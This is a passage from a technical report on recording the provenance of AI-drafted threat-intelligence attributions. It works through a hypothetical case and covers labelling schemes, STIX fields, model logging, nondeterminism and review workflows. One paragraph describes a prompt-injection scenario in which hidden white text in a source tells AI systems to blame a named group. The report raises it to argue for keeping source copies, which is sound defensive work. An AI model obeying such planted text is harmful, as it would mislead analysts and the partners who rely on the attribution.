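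Some claims have no source passage because the model relied on what it learned in training. The record should then contain "no source found" rather than an empty field, which a reader could mistake for an oversight. It should include a document that the agent found afterwards to fit the claim only if it also shows that the document came later.

### GCVE's labels for AI-assisted records

GCVE is an initiative for publishing vulnerability records, which describe known flaws in software. Its BCP-05-X-01 adds labels that show AI's role in producing a record. GCVE (2026) published version 1.2 on 14 June. BCP-05-X-01 does not cover attribution, but it addresses a similar problem, because readers receive a short technical text and want to know whether a machine wrote it and whether anyone checked it.

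The extension is optional, though GCVE recommends it wherever AI or other automated processing contributed. Its main fields work as follows.

`scope` shows whether a label covers the whole record or a single field, such as the description. If it covers a single field, `field_name` must identify which one. GCVE therefore lets publishers record AI's contribution to each field separately. A threat report could label individual judgements in the same way.

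`ai_level` has four values. "None" means no AI or other automated processing was used. "Assisted" means a human analyst remained the main author or decision-maker. "Augmented" means AI materially enriched, transformed, classified or summarised the information. "Generated" means AI produced the content with little or no human-authored input.

C-17 fits two of these labels. The agent wrote the judgement and A changed one phrase, which suggests "generated", but A and B made the decisions, which suggests "assisted". GCVE's own examples have the same difficulty. In one, a language model summarises a vendor's text, an analyst reviews it, and the label is "assisted". In another, an automated system summarises a vendor's text, an analyst reviews part of it, and the label is "augmented". The definition of "augmented" includes summarising, so that label seems to fit both. It is safer to record what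 the agent and the analyst each did and work out the label from that.

`review_status` can be "none", "partial" or "full". "Full" means that a human analyst fully reviewed the output, but GCVE does not specify what that involves. An analyst could reasonably choose "full" after checking every passage of J1, or after reading every word without opening a source.

`models` lists the models involved. Each entry can give a name, version, provider, identifier and web address, and `source` shows where the model came from or ran. The identifier can be a digest (a hash of the model file), which is far more precise than a product name.

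`gna_source` is the number of the organisation, which GCVE calls a numbering authority, responsible for the label or for a particular model's contribution. If one authority publishes a record and another ran the model, the label can show both, and the model's entry takes precedence over the one for the whole label. A similar arrangement would help when an intelligence agency republishes a judgement that a private firm's agent drafted. GCVE warns that the field identifies a source but does not guarantee that the content is correct.

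There are also `tags`, preferably from shared vocabularies, and a free-text `description` in which the publisher can explain what the AI did.

#### What the labels leave out

GCVE's schema has no field for the prompt, the documents the model read, the wording before a reviewer changed it, the reviewer's name or the time of the review. A publisher could put some of this in `description`, but software could not search it reliably. For C-17, the label could show that a human fully reviewed an AI-assisted judgement, but not that A was the reviewer, that the agent had written "likely", or that B approved the result.

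Most of its fields are optional. When AI took part, publishers "should" include the review status, the tags and, if they know them, the models and the responsible authority. In standards language, "should" allows exceptions, so a label with only a scope and the level "generated" would seem to comply.

Missing information is hard to interpret. If `review_status` is "none", the publisher has stated that nobody reviewed the content. If the field is absent, perhaps nobody reviewed it, or perhaps the publisher didn't fill in the field. Likewise, a record without any label may be entirely human work or may come from a publisher that has never used the extension, so software that counts a missing label as "no AI" will make mistakes.

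These are reasonable choices for a public label. Vulnerability records circulate widely, and analysts may not want their names on them. Small publishers may not know which model their software supplier uses. An organisation could attach GCVE-style labels to the judgements it shares and keep the prompt, the reviewer's name and the times in its own records, because it can't reconstruct those details later from the label.

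### What STIX can carry

STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression), maintained by the industry standards body OASIS, is the usual format for sending threat intelligence between systems. OASIS's *STIX Version 2.1* (2025), an errata notice, corrects details of the 2021 standard without changing what software must do to conform.

A STIX message consists of objects, such as a piece of malware, an indicator or a threat actor, and relationships between them. C-17 and group G would be two objects connected by an `attributed-to` relationship. In STIX this relationship links an attack to an attacker, but PROV uses almost the same name for the link between a document and its author. Each STIX relationship can have its own creator, confidence and references (OASIS, 2025). STIX can therefore represent the C-17 attribution as a separate unit, as a record for each judgement requires.

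Several of its standard fields are useful for provenance.

- **Creator.** `created_by_ref` identifies whoever created the object, which can be a person, an organisation or even an instance of a tool. It is usually optional, and a creator who leaves it out stays anonymous. There is room for only one creator, so the field can't show that the agent drafted the judgement and A changed it.
- **Confidence.** `confidence` is a number from 0 to 100 for how confident the creator is that the data are correct. "Roughly even chance" would be about 50. That leaves no standard field for the quality of the evidence, which ICD 203 treats separately.
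- **References.** `external_references` can hold the name and web address of each outside source. When there is an address, OASIS recommends adding a hash of the content, so that a partner can check whether the page still matches what the agent read. OASIS's own example of a reference to a threat report has no hash.
- **Notes.** A Note adds context or analysis to another object, and its optional `authors` field can name individual analysts. A's reason for lowering the likelihood would fit here, although nothing in the format proves that A wrote it.
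- **Opinions.** An Opinion, according to *STIX2.0 to STIX2.1 changes*, a page from the wiki of the sharing platform MISP, is an assessment of whether information from a different producer is correct. A partner could use one to disagree with the C-17 attribution. It suits A's edit less well, because A and the agent work for the same producer.

If the organisation used these fields, the six partners would receive the references to P1 and P2 along with the attribution. OASIS's *STIX 2.1 Interoperability Test Document Version 1.0* includes cases that test support for some of these fields, such as confidence, Notes and Opinions.

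STIX references point to an object's identifier, and OASIS recommends that the recipient read them as pointing to the object's latest version. If a judgement is revised from "likely" to "roughly even chance", a Note about the word "likely" could end up attached to the new wording, so the text of the Note should state which version it is about.

The Malware Analysis object in STIX 2.1 records the product that examined a file. It has optional fields for the versions of the product, its engine, its configuration and its detection definitions, and for when the analysis started and ended. STIX 2.1 has no equivalent object for a language model that attributes an intrusion, even though the model's output is probably harder to check.

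#### Adding AI details to STIX

Kim and Kim, two researchers at Kookmin University in Seoul, proposed a remedy at a conference in December 2025. Kim and Kim, in *A STIX Schema Design for Interoperable Feature Sharing Among AI Security Models*, describe three ways to add AI details:

1. Add properties for a model's identifier, name and score to an existing indicator.
2. Create a new type of object for the model, with its identifier, name, version, score and the features it used.
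3. Attach an extension to an observable object, such as a file, with the model's name, version, input and features.

The second and third designs include the model's version, which the first lacks. All three seem meant for detection models, which examine a file or an address and return a score. "Features used" makes sense for a program that classifies malware by its file structure, but it means little for an agent that read two reports and an incident file. The `input` field could perhaps hold a prompt, although Kim and Kim do not suggest this. None of the designs has a field for a reviewer or a review state, and the researchers leave checking the designs against the STIX standard to future work.

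The first two also use an outdated method. OASIS's draft *STIX Extension Definition Policy Version 1.0* (2025) recommends converting old-style custom properties and objects to formal extension definitions, because future versions of STIX may not support them. The third is closer to current practice, but it would need a formal extension definition too.

No official extension for AI provenance seems to have appeared since. OASIS's list of the committee's approved publications does not include one. A group may be using a private extension, which the draft policy allows.

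The committee did discuss a related request in April 2026. Markkanen (2026), in *Implementation observation concerning STIX trust-score modelling*, reported that a research project had created its own object to share computed trust scores, along with the method of calculation and references to the evidence behind each score. Jeffrey Mates, a computer scientist at the US Department of Defense, asked whether an extension of the Opinion object would work instead, since existing systems could then interpret at least the main result. Christian Studer of CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, agreed and said that the committee planned to discuss a shared repository of common extensions.

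Mates's argument also applies to AI provenance. If an organisation put the model version and review details in an extension of the `attributed-to` relationship, a partner whose software ignored the extension would still receive the attribution, its confidence and its references. If the organisation created a new type of object instead, the partner might not be able to use any of it.

### The full list of fields

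The list below has three tiers. The minimum tier is for any judgement shared outside the team that wrote it. The recommended tier adds the information needed to work out how the agent and the analyst reached the judgement. The high-stakes tier is for judgements that name an attacker to outsiders or could lead to arrests, sanctions or retaliation. C-17 belongs in the high-stakes tier because the organisation told six partners that G might be responsible.

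In the last column, "proposed" marks fields that have no dedicated equivalent in PROV, GCVE or STIX. The other fields have a basis in at least one of these. Some proposed fields follow from an intelligence directive, which the column names. The division into tiers is also a proposal. The entries show C-17 on the day of release, before anyone withdrew P1.

**Minimum**

| Field | C-17 entry | Basis |
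|---|---|---|
| Identifier and version | J-C17-01, version 2 | STIX `id`, `modified` |
| Judgement | Group G ran the C-17 intrusions | STIX `attributed-to` relationship |
| Likelihood in words | Roughly even chance | Proposed (ICD 203) |
| Sources | P1, P2 and F, each with the hash of a stored copy | PROV `wasDerivedFrom`, STIX `external_references` |
| AI's part | Agent drafted the judgement; A changed the likelihood | GCVE `ai_level`, `description` |
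| Model | example-model, snapshot of 1 August 2026 | GCVE `models` |
| Review state | Approved | Proposed; GCVE `review_status` covers only the extent of review |
| People responsible | Reviewer A, approver B | PROV `wasAssociatedWith` |
| Times (UTC) | Drafted 7 September 2026, 09:40; reviewed 7 September, 14:10; approved 8 September, 10:05 | PROV activity times |

**Recommended**

| Field | C-17 entry | Basis |
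|---|---|---|
| Passage pointers | Malware: F, section 4, and P1, paragraph 6. Domains: F, section 5, and P2, paragraph 3. | Proposed |
| Likelihood as a number | Agent 70, A 50 | STIX `confidence`, one value per version |
| Confidence in the evidence | Moderate | Proposed (ICD 203) |
| Earlier wording | Version 1: "likely" | PROV `wasDerivedFrom` |
| Reason for the change | A: other groups also use this malware | STIX Note |
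| Prompt | Stored copy of the full prompt for each response | Proposed |
| Outside checks | Malware hash: found in VirusTotal. Two domains: not found. | Proposed |
| Recipients | Six partners, all sent version 2 | Proposed (ICD 505) |

**High-stakes**

| Field | C-17 entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Everything the agent opened | P1, P2 and F | PROV `used` |
| Search terms | Stored separately, with restricted access | Proposed |
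| What the reviewers opened | A: the draft and F. B: the final report only. | PROV `used` |
| Independence of sources | Whether P2 relies on P1: not checked | Proposed (ICD 206) |
| Alternatives considered | Another group copied G's tools: not ruled out | Proposed (ICD 203) |
| Dependent judgements | None at release | PROV `wasDerivedFrom`, read in reverse |
| Protection against alteration | Hash of this record in an append-only log | Proposed |

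## Recording the model and the prompt

The C-17 record names a model snapshot and links to a stored copy of each prompt. It is tempting to conclude that anyone who has both could reproduce the agent's judgement. That conclusion needs four premises:

- The recorded name identifies the model that answered.
- The stored prompt contains everything the model read.
- The same model gives the same answer to the same prompt.
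- The model is still available.

Good logging can largely establish which model produced an answer and from what input. Identical answers are much harder to guarantee, and a customer can't keep using a hosted model after its provider retires it.

### Which model answered

A record can identify a model in four ways, which differ a good deal in precision.

| Identifier | C-17 example | What it leaves open |
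|---|---|---|
| Product name | "Example Assistant" | Which of several models the product used that day |
| Alias | example-model | Which version the provider had assigned to the name at the time |
| Snapshot | example-model, 1 August 2026 | The software and hardware that ran it |
| Weight digest | Hash of the file that holds the model's weights | The software and hardware that ran it |

A digest of the weight file distinguishes a full model from a compressed, lower-memory copy that a hosting company might offer under the same name. Only someone who has the file can compute the digest, so a customer of a hosted model usually has to trust the snapshot name that the provider reports.

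OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that standardises how software logs its operations. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* define one field for the model that the software requested and another for the model that responded. In the example values, the requested model is an alias, `gpt-4`, and the responding model is a dated snapshot, `gpt-4-0613`. The conventions require the requested name whenever it is available, but only recommend recording the responding one. A log that records only the alias could therefore still follow the conventions.

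The two names can also differ because a different model answered. A service may route simple requests to a cheaper model, or switch to another when the preferred model is overloaded. Suppose the C-17 agent made thirty requests, and a smaller model answered one of them after a timeout. If that response contained the word "likely", a record that names the main model for the whole run would attribute the most important judgement to the wrong model. Software should log which model produced each response, and link each judgement to the response it came from.

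Even then, the name is only what the service reported. OpenTelemetry warns that the recorded provider may differ from the actual one, because many platforms accept requests in OpenAI's format and may pass them to models from other companies. It suggests using the server's address as a further clue. It also recommends keeping each response's identifier, which the provider could look up if the customer later disputed which model had answered.

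OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for OpenAI client operations* extend the general fields to cover details specific to OpenAI's services. OpenTelemetry has a field for OpenAI's "system fingerprint", a code for the configuration that served a request. If the fingerprint changed between two runs on the same snapshot, the investigator would have reason to suspect the serving system.

These field names may still change. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved its AI conventions to a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official release from it by 21 August. An organisation should therefore store the version of the conventions it used, or somebody reading the log later may misinterpret it.

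### Settings, tools and the agent's code

A model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the sampling settings control how the software picks one. The best-known setting is temperature. At 0 the software always takes the most probable token, while higher values give less probable tokens a better chance. Other settings exclude unlikely tokens, discourage repetition or limit the length of the response.

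If a request omits a setting, the provider's default applies, and the provider may later change that default. The record should therefore contain the value used or, if the provider doesn't disclose it, the word "default". Many recent models also let the customer choose how much reasoning the model does before answering. OpenTelemetry's older list of fields has no entry for this setting, so the organisation would have to add one.

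Two fields that OpenTelemetry recommends help check other parts of the record. The first is the reason the model stopped. If it reached its length limit, the end of the draft is missing, and caveats often come at the end. The second is the number of tokens in the prompt. If the provider counted 60,000 and the stored copy contains 45,000, the copy is probably incomplete or the provider added text.

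An agent also depends on ordinary software. One version of a PDF-to-text converter may drop a table of domains that the next version keeps. A search tool may return different results after its operator updates the index. The agent's own code determines how many documents to open, how much of each to put in the prompt and what to do when a request fails. If the code cuts every document after 20 pages, the agent will never read the second half of a 40-page report, regardless of its instructions.

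The record should therefore include the version of each tool and the commit identifier of the agent's code. These take little storage space, and an investigator may need them to explain why a document the agent "opened" had little influence on the draft.

### The parts of a prompt

The C-17 prompt included much more than the typed sentence a reviewer might expect to see, and different people and programs supplied its parts.

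| Part | Who or what supplies it | In the C-17 run |
|---|---|---|
| Template | The agent's developers | Fixed text with blanks for the task and the documents |
| Standing instructions | The developers or the organisation | Use the standard likelihood terms and cite a source for each judgement |
| Task | An analyst | Assess who is behind C-17 |
| Retrieved text | Publishers and the organisation's own files | Passages from P1, P2 and F |
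| Tool results | The tools that the agent called | VirusTotal has the malware's hash but neither domain |

Keeping the parts separate helps to locate a fault. Suppose the standing instructions told the agent always to name the most likely group. If forty of its attributions turned out to be overconfident, that instruction would be an obvious possible cause, and the organisation could find every judgement made under it by searching for that version of the text. If instead one sentence in P1 misled the agent, the problem would probably be limited to judgements that relied on P1.

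The organisation should also be able to rebuild the exact text sent to the model, because the code may have shortened the parts of the prompt or changed their order. It should be able to check the rebuilt text against a hash taken when the prompt was sent. To save storage, software can store each document once and record where it appeared in each prompt. If the three C-17 documents contain 60,000 words in total and all thirty requests include them in full, this means storing 60,000 words of documents rather than 1.8 million.

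OpenTelemetry's logging conventions make the standing instructions, input messages, output messages and tool definitions opt-in, partly because they can be large and contain sensitive information. An organisation that keeps the defaults could therefore have the model's name, the token counts and the time of every request, but no prompt. Even when messages are recorded, logging software may shorten them. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* describes an optional event that stores the inputs and outputs separately from the rest of the log, so the organisation could put stricter access controls on them.

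A hosted service may add instructions that its customers can't see, or run a web search itself and return only the answer and some links. The organisation using the service then can't record everything the model was given. For high-stakes judgements, it is better for the agent to fetch documents with the organisation's own tools, so that the organisation has a copy of the documents that went into the prompt.

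### A published prompt for threat intelligence

*Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Meng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) includes the prompt used to test fifteen models. The prompt gives careful instructions, but it also shows how much a template leaves out.

The prompt assigns the model the role of a threat intelligence analyst and "strict schema-enforcer". The model must use only the supplied material, invent no identifiers and return a single structured response. If the evidence is insufficient, it must return a status meaning "need more context" and list what is missing. The prompt has blanks for the task, the case number, a cut-off date, short document extracts, structured data feeds and guidance for the task. It has no blank for new tool results because it forbids browsing.

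The published text is a template, so it doesn't show what any model was given in a particular case. If the C-17 organisation stored only a template like this, an investigator would know that the agent had received some extracts from P1 but not which ones. The response format has a similar gap, because its evidence field holds the identifier of a document or indicator and there is no field for the passage.

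Some of the instructions also describe things that a prompt can't enforce. For example, the template includes the temperature, but the serving software ignores that number and uses the one in the request settings, so an investigator should look for the value in those settings. The template also calls the cut-off date a "hard knowledge freeze". The researchers can exclude later documents from the prompt, but they can't remove what the model learned in training. If a model answered correctly about a 2023 attack, it might have worked out the answer from the extracts or learned it from later news coverage during training.

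The response format is more helpful on alternatives. It has fields for several candidate groups, with a score for each, and for the signs for and against a false flag, where attackers imitate another group. An agent filling in those fields for C-17 would have to address the possibility that somebody copied G's tools. A reviewer could then see whether the agent had any evidence against that possibility or had just entered a low score.

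#### How the models failed

Meng and colleagues combined existing benchmarks with public databases and threat reports. They tested general-purpose models such as GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5, as well as smaller cybersecurity models. GPT-5 chose the right attacker from a list of candidates in 89 per cent of cases. It was weaker at recognising false flags, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.68, although no other model did better.

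The researchers sorted the failures into three groups. The percentages are shares of the whole dataset, and one case can count in several groups.

| Type of failure | General-purpose models | Cybersecurity models |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictory knowledge: sources disagree or are out of date | 36% | 26% |
| Constrained generalisation: the model applies familiar patterns to a new threat | 34% | 31% |
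| Spurious correlation: the model connects things that merely appear together | 20% | 12% |

One of their case studies concerns the 2023 attacks on MOVEit, a file-transfer product. A model attributed the attacks to a group called Silence because of a downloader associated with that group, although later evidence pointed to another group, Cl0p. An investigator would need the stored prompt to explain a mistake like this in a real report. If the prompt contained only the early reports, either the agent's search missed the later evidence or that evidence did not exist yet. If the prompt also contained the later evidence, the model failed to use it.

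The researchers also tested two sets of remedies. One changed the retrieved text, for example by grouping it by source and adding dates. The other changed the instructions, for example by requiring the model to explain why its sources disagreed. In general-purpose models, failures caused by conflicting reports fell from 25 per cent of cases to 15 per cent with better instructions, 7 per cent with better retrieval and 4 per cent with both. Instructions worked better than retrieval against some other failures, such as treating a victim's industry as evidence of who attacked it. Because the retrieved text and the instructions both affected the results, a record that keeps only one of them could omit the cause of a mistake.

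There is reason for some caution about the exact percentages. Models sorted most of the failures and people checked the uncertain cases, but all four sorting models came from the same families as models under test. The researchers compared the result with human labels and found similar proportions, which supports the overall pattern but gives less assurance about any individual case. Several tasks also scored answers by word overlap with a reference answer, which can penalise a correct answer in different words.

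Meng and colleagues recommend attaching a quotation, a source and a time to every major claim, and keeping an audit trail of which evidence supported which claim. This is similar to the passage pointers in the C-17 record, but it usefully adds a date for each piece of evidence.

### Why the exact text of a source matters

The C-17 record links to stored copies of P1 and P2 because publishers can change their pages. Public web archives are not a reliable substitute, since their copy may be from a different day. Websites can also send different text to different visitors, so an analyst who opens the page in a browser may not see the text the agent received.

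Deliberate manipulation is a more serious problem. A language model processes its instructions and its sources as one stream of text, so it can treat a sentence in a source as an instruction. This is called prompt injection. Suppose P2 contained white text on a white background telling AI systems to attribute the activity to group G. An analyst reading the page would not see it, but the software that extracts text for the agent would pick it up, and whoever planted it could delete it the next day.

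The organisation should therefore keep both the original file for each source and the extracted text that went into the prompt. A screenshot would miss the white letters, and the original file alone wouldn't show whether the extraction software had kept them. With both, an investigator can find the line and search other prompts for it. The investigator still couldn't be sure that the line changed the agent's conclusion, because the agent might have named G anyway.

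Stored text can also resolve doubts about a source. If a partner claims that P1 never mentioned the malware, the organisation can produce the paragraph the agent read. Its hash shows that the copy hasn't changed since the organisation recorded it, provided nobody has changed the hash too.

### Why the same input can give a different answer

The same model and prompt can produce different answers even at temperature 0, where the software always picks the most probable token. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab describes giving an open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times.

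All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed on Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". More differences followed because each new token depends on those before it.

The cause is rounding. Computers store most numbers in a model to a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can affect the result. Thinking Machines Lab gives an extreme example:

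$$(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20} = 0 \qquad \text{but} \qquad 0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20}) = 0.1$$

In the first sum, 0.1 is too small to survive next to such a large number. In the second, the large numbers cancel first.

According to Thinking Machines Lab, a language model's answer to a prompt can depend on how busy the server is. The server handles requests from many users in batches, and it may split up long additions differently depending on how many requests are in the batch. The lab disagrees with the common explanation that answers vary because the many parts of a graphics processor (GPU) finish in an unpredictable order. When a language model answers, the same calculation on the same GPU normally gives the same result every time.

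Rounding differences are usually too small to change the output, because one token is far more probable than the rest, but they can change it when two tokens are nearly tied. Suppose the C-17 model gives "likely" a probability of 0.4001 and "roughly" 0.3999. A rounding difference that shifts the gap by 0.0003 would reverse the order, and the software would then take "roughly". The model may write a sensible paragraph in support of whichever word the software takes. A judgement close to the boundary between two likelihood terms could therefore change category without any change in the evidence.

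Thinking Machines Lab fixed the problem by making the additions follow the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical. In a separate test with a smaller model, the fix increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42, though the researchers had not put much effort into speed. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes the same approach in SGLang, a widely used program for running models.

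Even with this fix, a different GPU type or software version can change the result. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports significant differences after changes in batch size, the number of GPUs or the GPU version. Reasoning models were especially sensitive, because a small difference early on could change the rest of their reasoning. An agent has more opportunities to diverge, since one changed word in a search query can lead it to different documents.

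A random seed fixes the random choices that sampling makes at higher temperatures, but it does not guarantee the same output. OpenTelemetry describes requests with the same seed only as "more likely" to return the same result.

### How much answers vary on threat reports

How often a model changes its answer about an attack matters more than harmless differences in how it words Feynman's birthplace. In *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma (2025) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2 on 350 reports about 86 groups. The reports averaged about 3,000 words, whereas much of the earlier work used single sentences or paragraphs.

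In one task the models extracted facts from a report. In the other they received a group's name and description and had to supply further facts from what they had learned in training. The table shows results when the models were given no examples or extra training. The last column is GPT-4o's expected calibration error, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy.

| Task | Precision | Recall | GPT-4o calibration error |
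|---|---|---|---|
| Extract the attacker's name | 0.87–0.89 | 0.87–0.89 | 0.16 |
| Extract the campaign (attacker and start date) | 0.72–0.77 | 0.72–0.77 | 0.25 |
| Extract the vulnerabilities used | 0.67–0.72 | 0.87–0.90 | 0.28 |
| Extract the method of attack | 0.53–0.68 | 0.74–0.83 | 0.13 |
| Supply the group's country | 0.70–0.78 | 0.70–0.78 | 0.19 |
| Supply the vulnerabilities it has used | 0.10–0.21 | 0.06–0.17 | 0.15 |

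Extracting an attacker's name from a report is much easier than attributing an intrusion, because the report's author has already made the attribution. The models still got roughly one name in nine wrong. They were far worse at recalling which vulnerabilities a group had used, which is a good reason to mark claims that have no source in the prompt.

Mezzi and colleagues got mixed results from extra training and from putting examples in the prompt, though they conclude that these rarely help. Extra training reduced GPT-4o's score for attackers' names from 0.87 to 0.68 but raised Gemini's F1 score for methods of attack from 0.71 to 0.87. All three models extracted vulnerabilities better when the prompt contained examples.

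To measure consistency, the researchers ran each prompt ten times at temperature 0 with the same seed, then calculated a range for the average score. The ranges were at most 0.03 wide for extraction and up to 0.06 wide for facts from training. For example, Gemini's recall for vulnerabilities ranged from 0.19 to 0.25.

These ranges can't show how often the answer about a single report changed. Suppose a model names the right attacker in 85 of 100 reports on each of two runs. Between runs, ten answers could change from right to wrong and ten from wrong to right, so twenty would change while the score stayed at 85 per cent. An investigator looking into C-17 cares about one answer, and the study's averages are of limited help in judging whether that answer would change.

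For the calibration results, the researchers calculated GPT-4o's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the tokens in its answer. This measure is different from the confidence expressed by a word such as "likely" in a draft, and from the quality of the evidence. A calibration error of 0.16 for attackers' names means that the model's confidence and its accuracy differed by about 16 percentage points on average. If the C-17 organisation stores token probabilities, it should label them clearly so that nobody mistakes them for the probability that G was responsible.

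All three models are now old. Meng and colleagues have since tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5, whose developers have also released newer models. That study used different tasks and data, so the two sets of scores can't show whether models have become more consistent. To learn how its own agent behaves, an organisation would have to run it repeatedly on its own cases and compare individual answers.

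### Reconstruction and replay

"Reproducing" a judgement can mean reconstruction or replay. Reconstruction uses stored records to establish what the agent read and wrote and what people decided. Replay runs the same model on the same prompt again to see what it outputs now.

Reconstruction does not require the model. If the organisation kept the sources, prompts, responses and edits, an investigator can follow C-17 from the paragraph in P1 to the agent's "likely" and A's "roughly even chance", even if the server is busy or the model has been retired. The main threats are missing text and altered records.

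Replaying a prompt requires the model, and the result is easy to misread. Suppose the snapshot is still available in October, and an investigator runs the final C-17 prompt twenty times. Sixteen responses contain "likely" and four contain "roughly even chance". The original response was therefore fairly typical, though the model sometimes produced the wording that A preferred. But the stored prompt still contains the withdrawn report, so all twenty responses may depend on the same bad evidence, and their agreement does not strengthen the case against G.

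Twenty identical responses would not prove that the model always gives that answer. In the Feynman experiment, 8 of 1,000 answers contained "New York City". If the runs were independent, someone who ran the prompt twenty times would have had about an 85 per cent chance of never seeing it ($0.992^{20} \approx 0.85$).

One different response from an ordinary server does not prove that somebody falsified the record, either. The test is much stronger if the organisation runs the model itself, with the fix for batch sizes and the same hardware and software as before. The output should then match exactly, so a mismatch would mean that the stored prompt, settings, version or response was wrong.

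Running the whole agent again is different from replay. The agent's searches would return today's pages, including the withdrawal notice for P1, and it would build new prompts from them. The new judgement may well be useful, but it would rest on new evidence and couldn't show what the agent did in September.

An organisation can replay a prompt on a hosted model only until the provider retires the snapshot. The provider might offer a successor, perhaps under the same alias, but running the prompt on it produces a new judgement. The organisation should record that judgement separately, with the model and prompt that produced it, and keep the old response unchanged.

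An organisation can avoid this by using a model with downloadable weights and keeping the weights, the serving software and access to compatible hardware. The model in the Feynman experiment has 235 billion parameters, so its weights alone take up about 470 gigabytes at two bytes each. Keeping all this may be worthwhile if a court could ask for an exact replay. For most threat reports it probably isn't, especially if a rented model would produce better analysis.

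### Why logged reasoning is not proof

Reconstruction can establish what the agent wrote about its reasons, but not what caused its answer. Many models write out some reasoning before they respond, but they generate this text in the same way as any other, so it isn't a log of the decision. The calculations that produce each word happen inside the network, and the written reasons may omit some of what influenced them.

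The C-17 agent wrote that the malware and the domain registrations pointed to group G. That evidence may have decided the attribution, but the model may also have chosen G because P1's headline named it, or because G appeared so often in the training data that the model tended to choose it for any similar intrusion. The agent could have written the same paragraph about malware in each case. If the model wrote its reasons after its conclusion, they may simply be the best available defence of it. Some services also return only a summary of the reasoning, which is a further step removed from whatever happened in the model.

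An experiment is better evidence of a cause. Meng and colleagues change details that should not matter, such as a report's date or the victim's industry, and check whether the model's answer changes. An investigator could do the same with C-17 by replacing G's name in P1's headline and running both versions many times, since a single changed answer could result from rounding. If "likely" became much less common, the headline probably influenced the answer, whether or not the agent had mentioned it. The experiment only works if the model is still available, and it shows how the model tends to respond, not exactly what happened on 7 September.

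The logged reasoning is still worth keeping. It may contain a doubt missing from the draft, or refer to a document that the reviewer should open. The organisation should label it with a name such as "stated reasons", so that nobody later cites it as the cause of the judgement.

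## Draft, reviewed, approved and withdrawn states

An investigator can use the stored prompts and responses to establish what the C-17 agent wrote. To judge whether the organisation should have sent the draft to six partners, the investigator also needs to know what people did with it after the agent wrote it. A judgement's review state is a short label for how far that work has progressed. The label is useful only if the people who set it and the people who read it define it the same way.

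### What each state means

| State | What has happened | What the judgement may be used for |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | An agent or a person has written it | Work inside the team. Nobody should act on it or cite it in another judgement. |
| Reviewed | A named person has checked this version against its sources | Internal analysis, and submission for approval |
| Approved | A named person with authority has permitted a stated use of this version | That use, such as sharing with six named partners |
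| Withdrawn | The organisation has ended its permission to use the judgement | Investigation and correction |

A reviewer assesses the evidence for a judgement, and an approver decides on its use. Even if a reviewer finds that the sources fully support the C-17 attribution, B might refuse to release it because the incident file would identify a customer. B might also approve a weakly supported judgement as an early warning if the wording makes the weakness clear.

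Some software records review and approval in a single action. In Whitehall Publisher, a UK government publishing system, for example, an editor who checks a document after an urgent release selects "Approve" when satisfied, according to *Publish standard content types*.

Neither state measures confidence. A careful review may well find that the evidence is thin, so a judgement can be reviewed and still have low confidence. Like the rest of the record, the state has no bearing on whether G was responsible. A partner who receives "approved, roughly even chance" should understand that B permitted the release, and shouldn't count B's approval as further evidence against G.

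### The permitted moves

A transition is a permitted move from one state to another, with conditions on who may make it. Software can refuse any other move. Under the transitions below, a draft could go straight to "approved" only by the urgent route, which would leave an entry showing that the route was used.

| Move | Who may make it | What the log records |
|---|---|---|
| New → draft | Agent or analyst | Author, text and, for an agent, the model snapshot |
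| Draft → reviewed | An analyst who did not write the draft | Sources opened, sources not opened, objections |
| Draft or reviewed → draft (returned) | Reviewer or approver | Reason for returning it |
| Reviewed → approved | A manager with authority over the intended use | Permitted use, recipients, hash of the approved text |
| Reviewed or approved → draft (edited) | Anyone with editing rights; the software makes the move automatically | Old and new wording, editor, reason |
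| Draft → approved (urgent) | Duty manager | Reason for skipping review, deadline for a later review |
| Any state → withdrawn | Approver or deputy | Reason, versions affected, recipients to notify |
| Withdrawn → draft | Analyst | Reason for reopening, link to the withdrawn version |

Every entry also needs the time, whoever made the move, the version of the judgement and the version of these rules.

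The log has to be separate from the judgement's current state. *Use domain events to record edition history* (2026) describes what went wrong when a UK government tool for managing reusable content worked out a document's history from its current state. If an editor scheduled a document and then published it immediately, the tool cleared the scheduled time, and the history page failed when it tried to display the scheduling. If a document went through several rounds of review, only the final outcome survived.

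The developers decided to write a separate event for each action, with the previous state, the new state and the details at that moment. A skipped review gets its own event. The event for a completed review distinguishes the reviewer from the person who recorded the review. The developers expect to rebuild older histories only approximately, because the tool had already overwritten some outcomes.

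The software should also save the event and the change of state together. If it saved them separately, a crash between the two could leave a judgement approved with no entry showing who approved it. Sanity's *History and audit trail*, the documentation for a commercial publishing system, describes saving both in one database transaction, so either both succeed or neither does. Sanity treats the person and the reason as optional in some entries, but for judgements about attackers it would be better to require both whenever a person changes the state.

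### C-17 from draft to approved

| Time (UTC) | Event | Version | Made by | Details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 September, 09:40 | Created as draft | 1, "likely" | Agent | Snapshot of 1 August |
| 7 September, 14:10 | Edited | 2, "roughly even chance" | A | Other groups also use this malware |
| 7 September, 14:10 | Draft → reviewed | 2 | A | Opened the draft and F, but not P1 or P2 |
| 8 September, 10:05 | Reviewed → approved | 2 | B | For six partners; opened the final report only |

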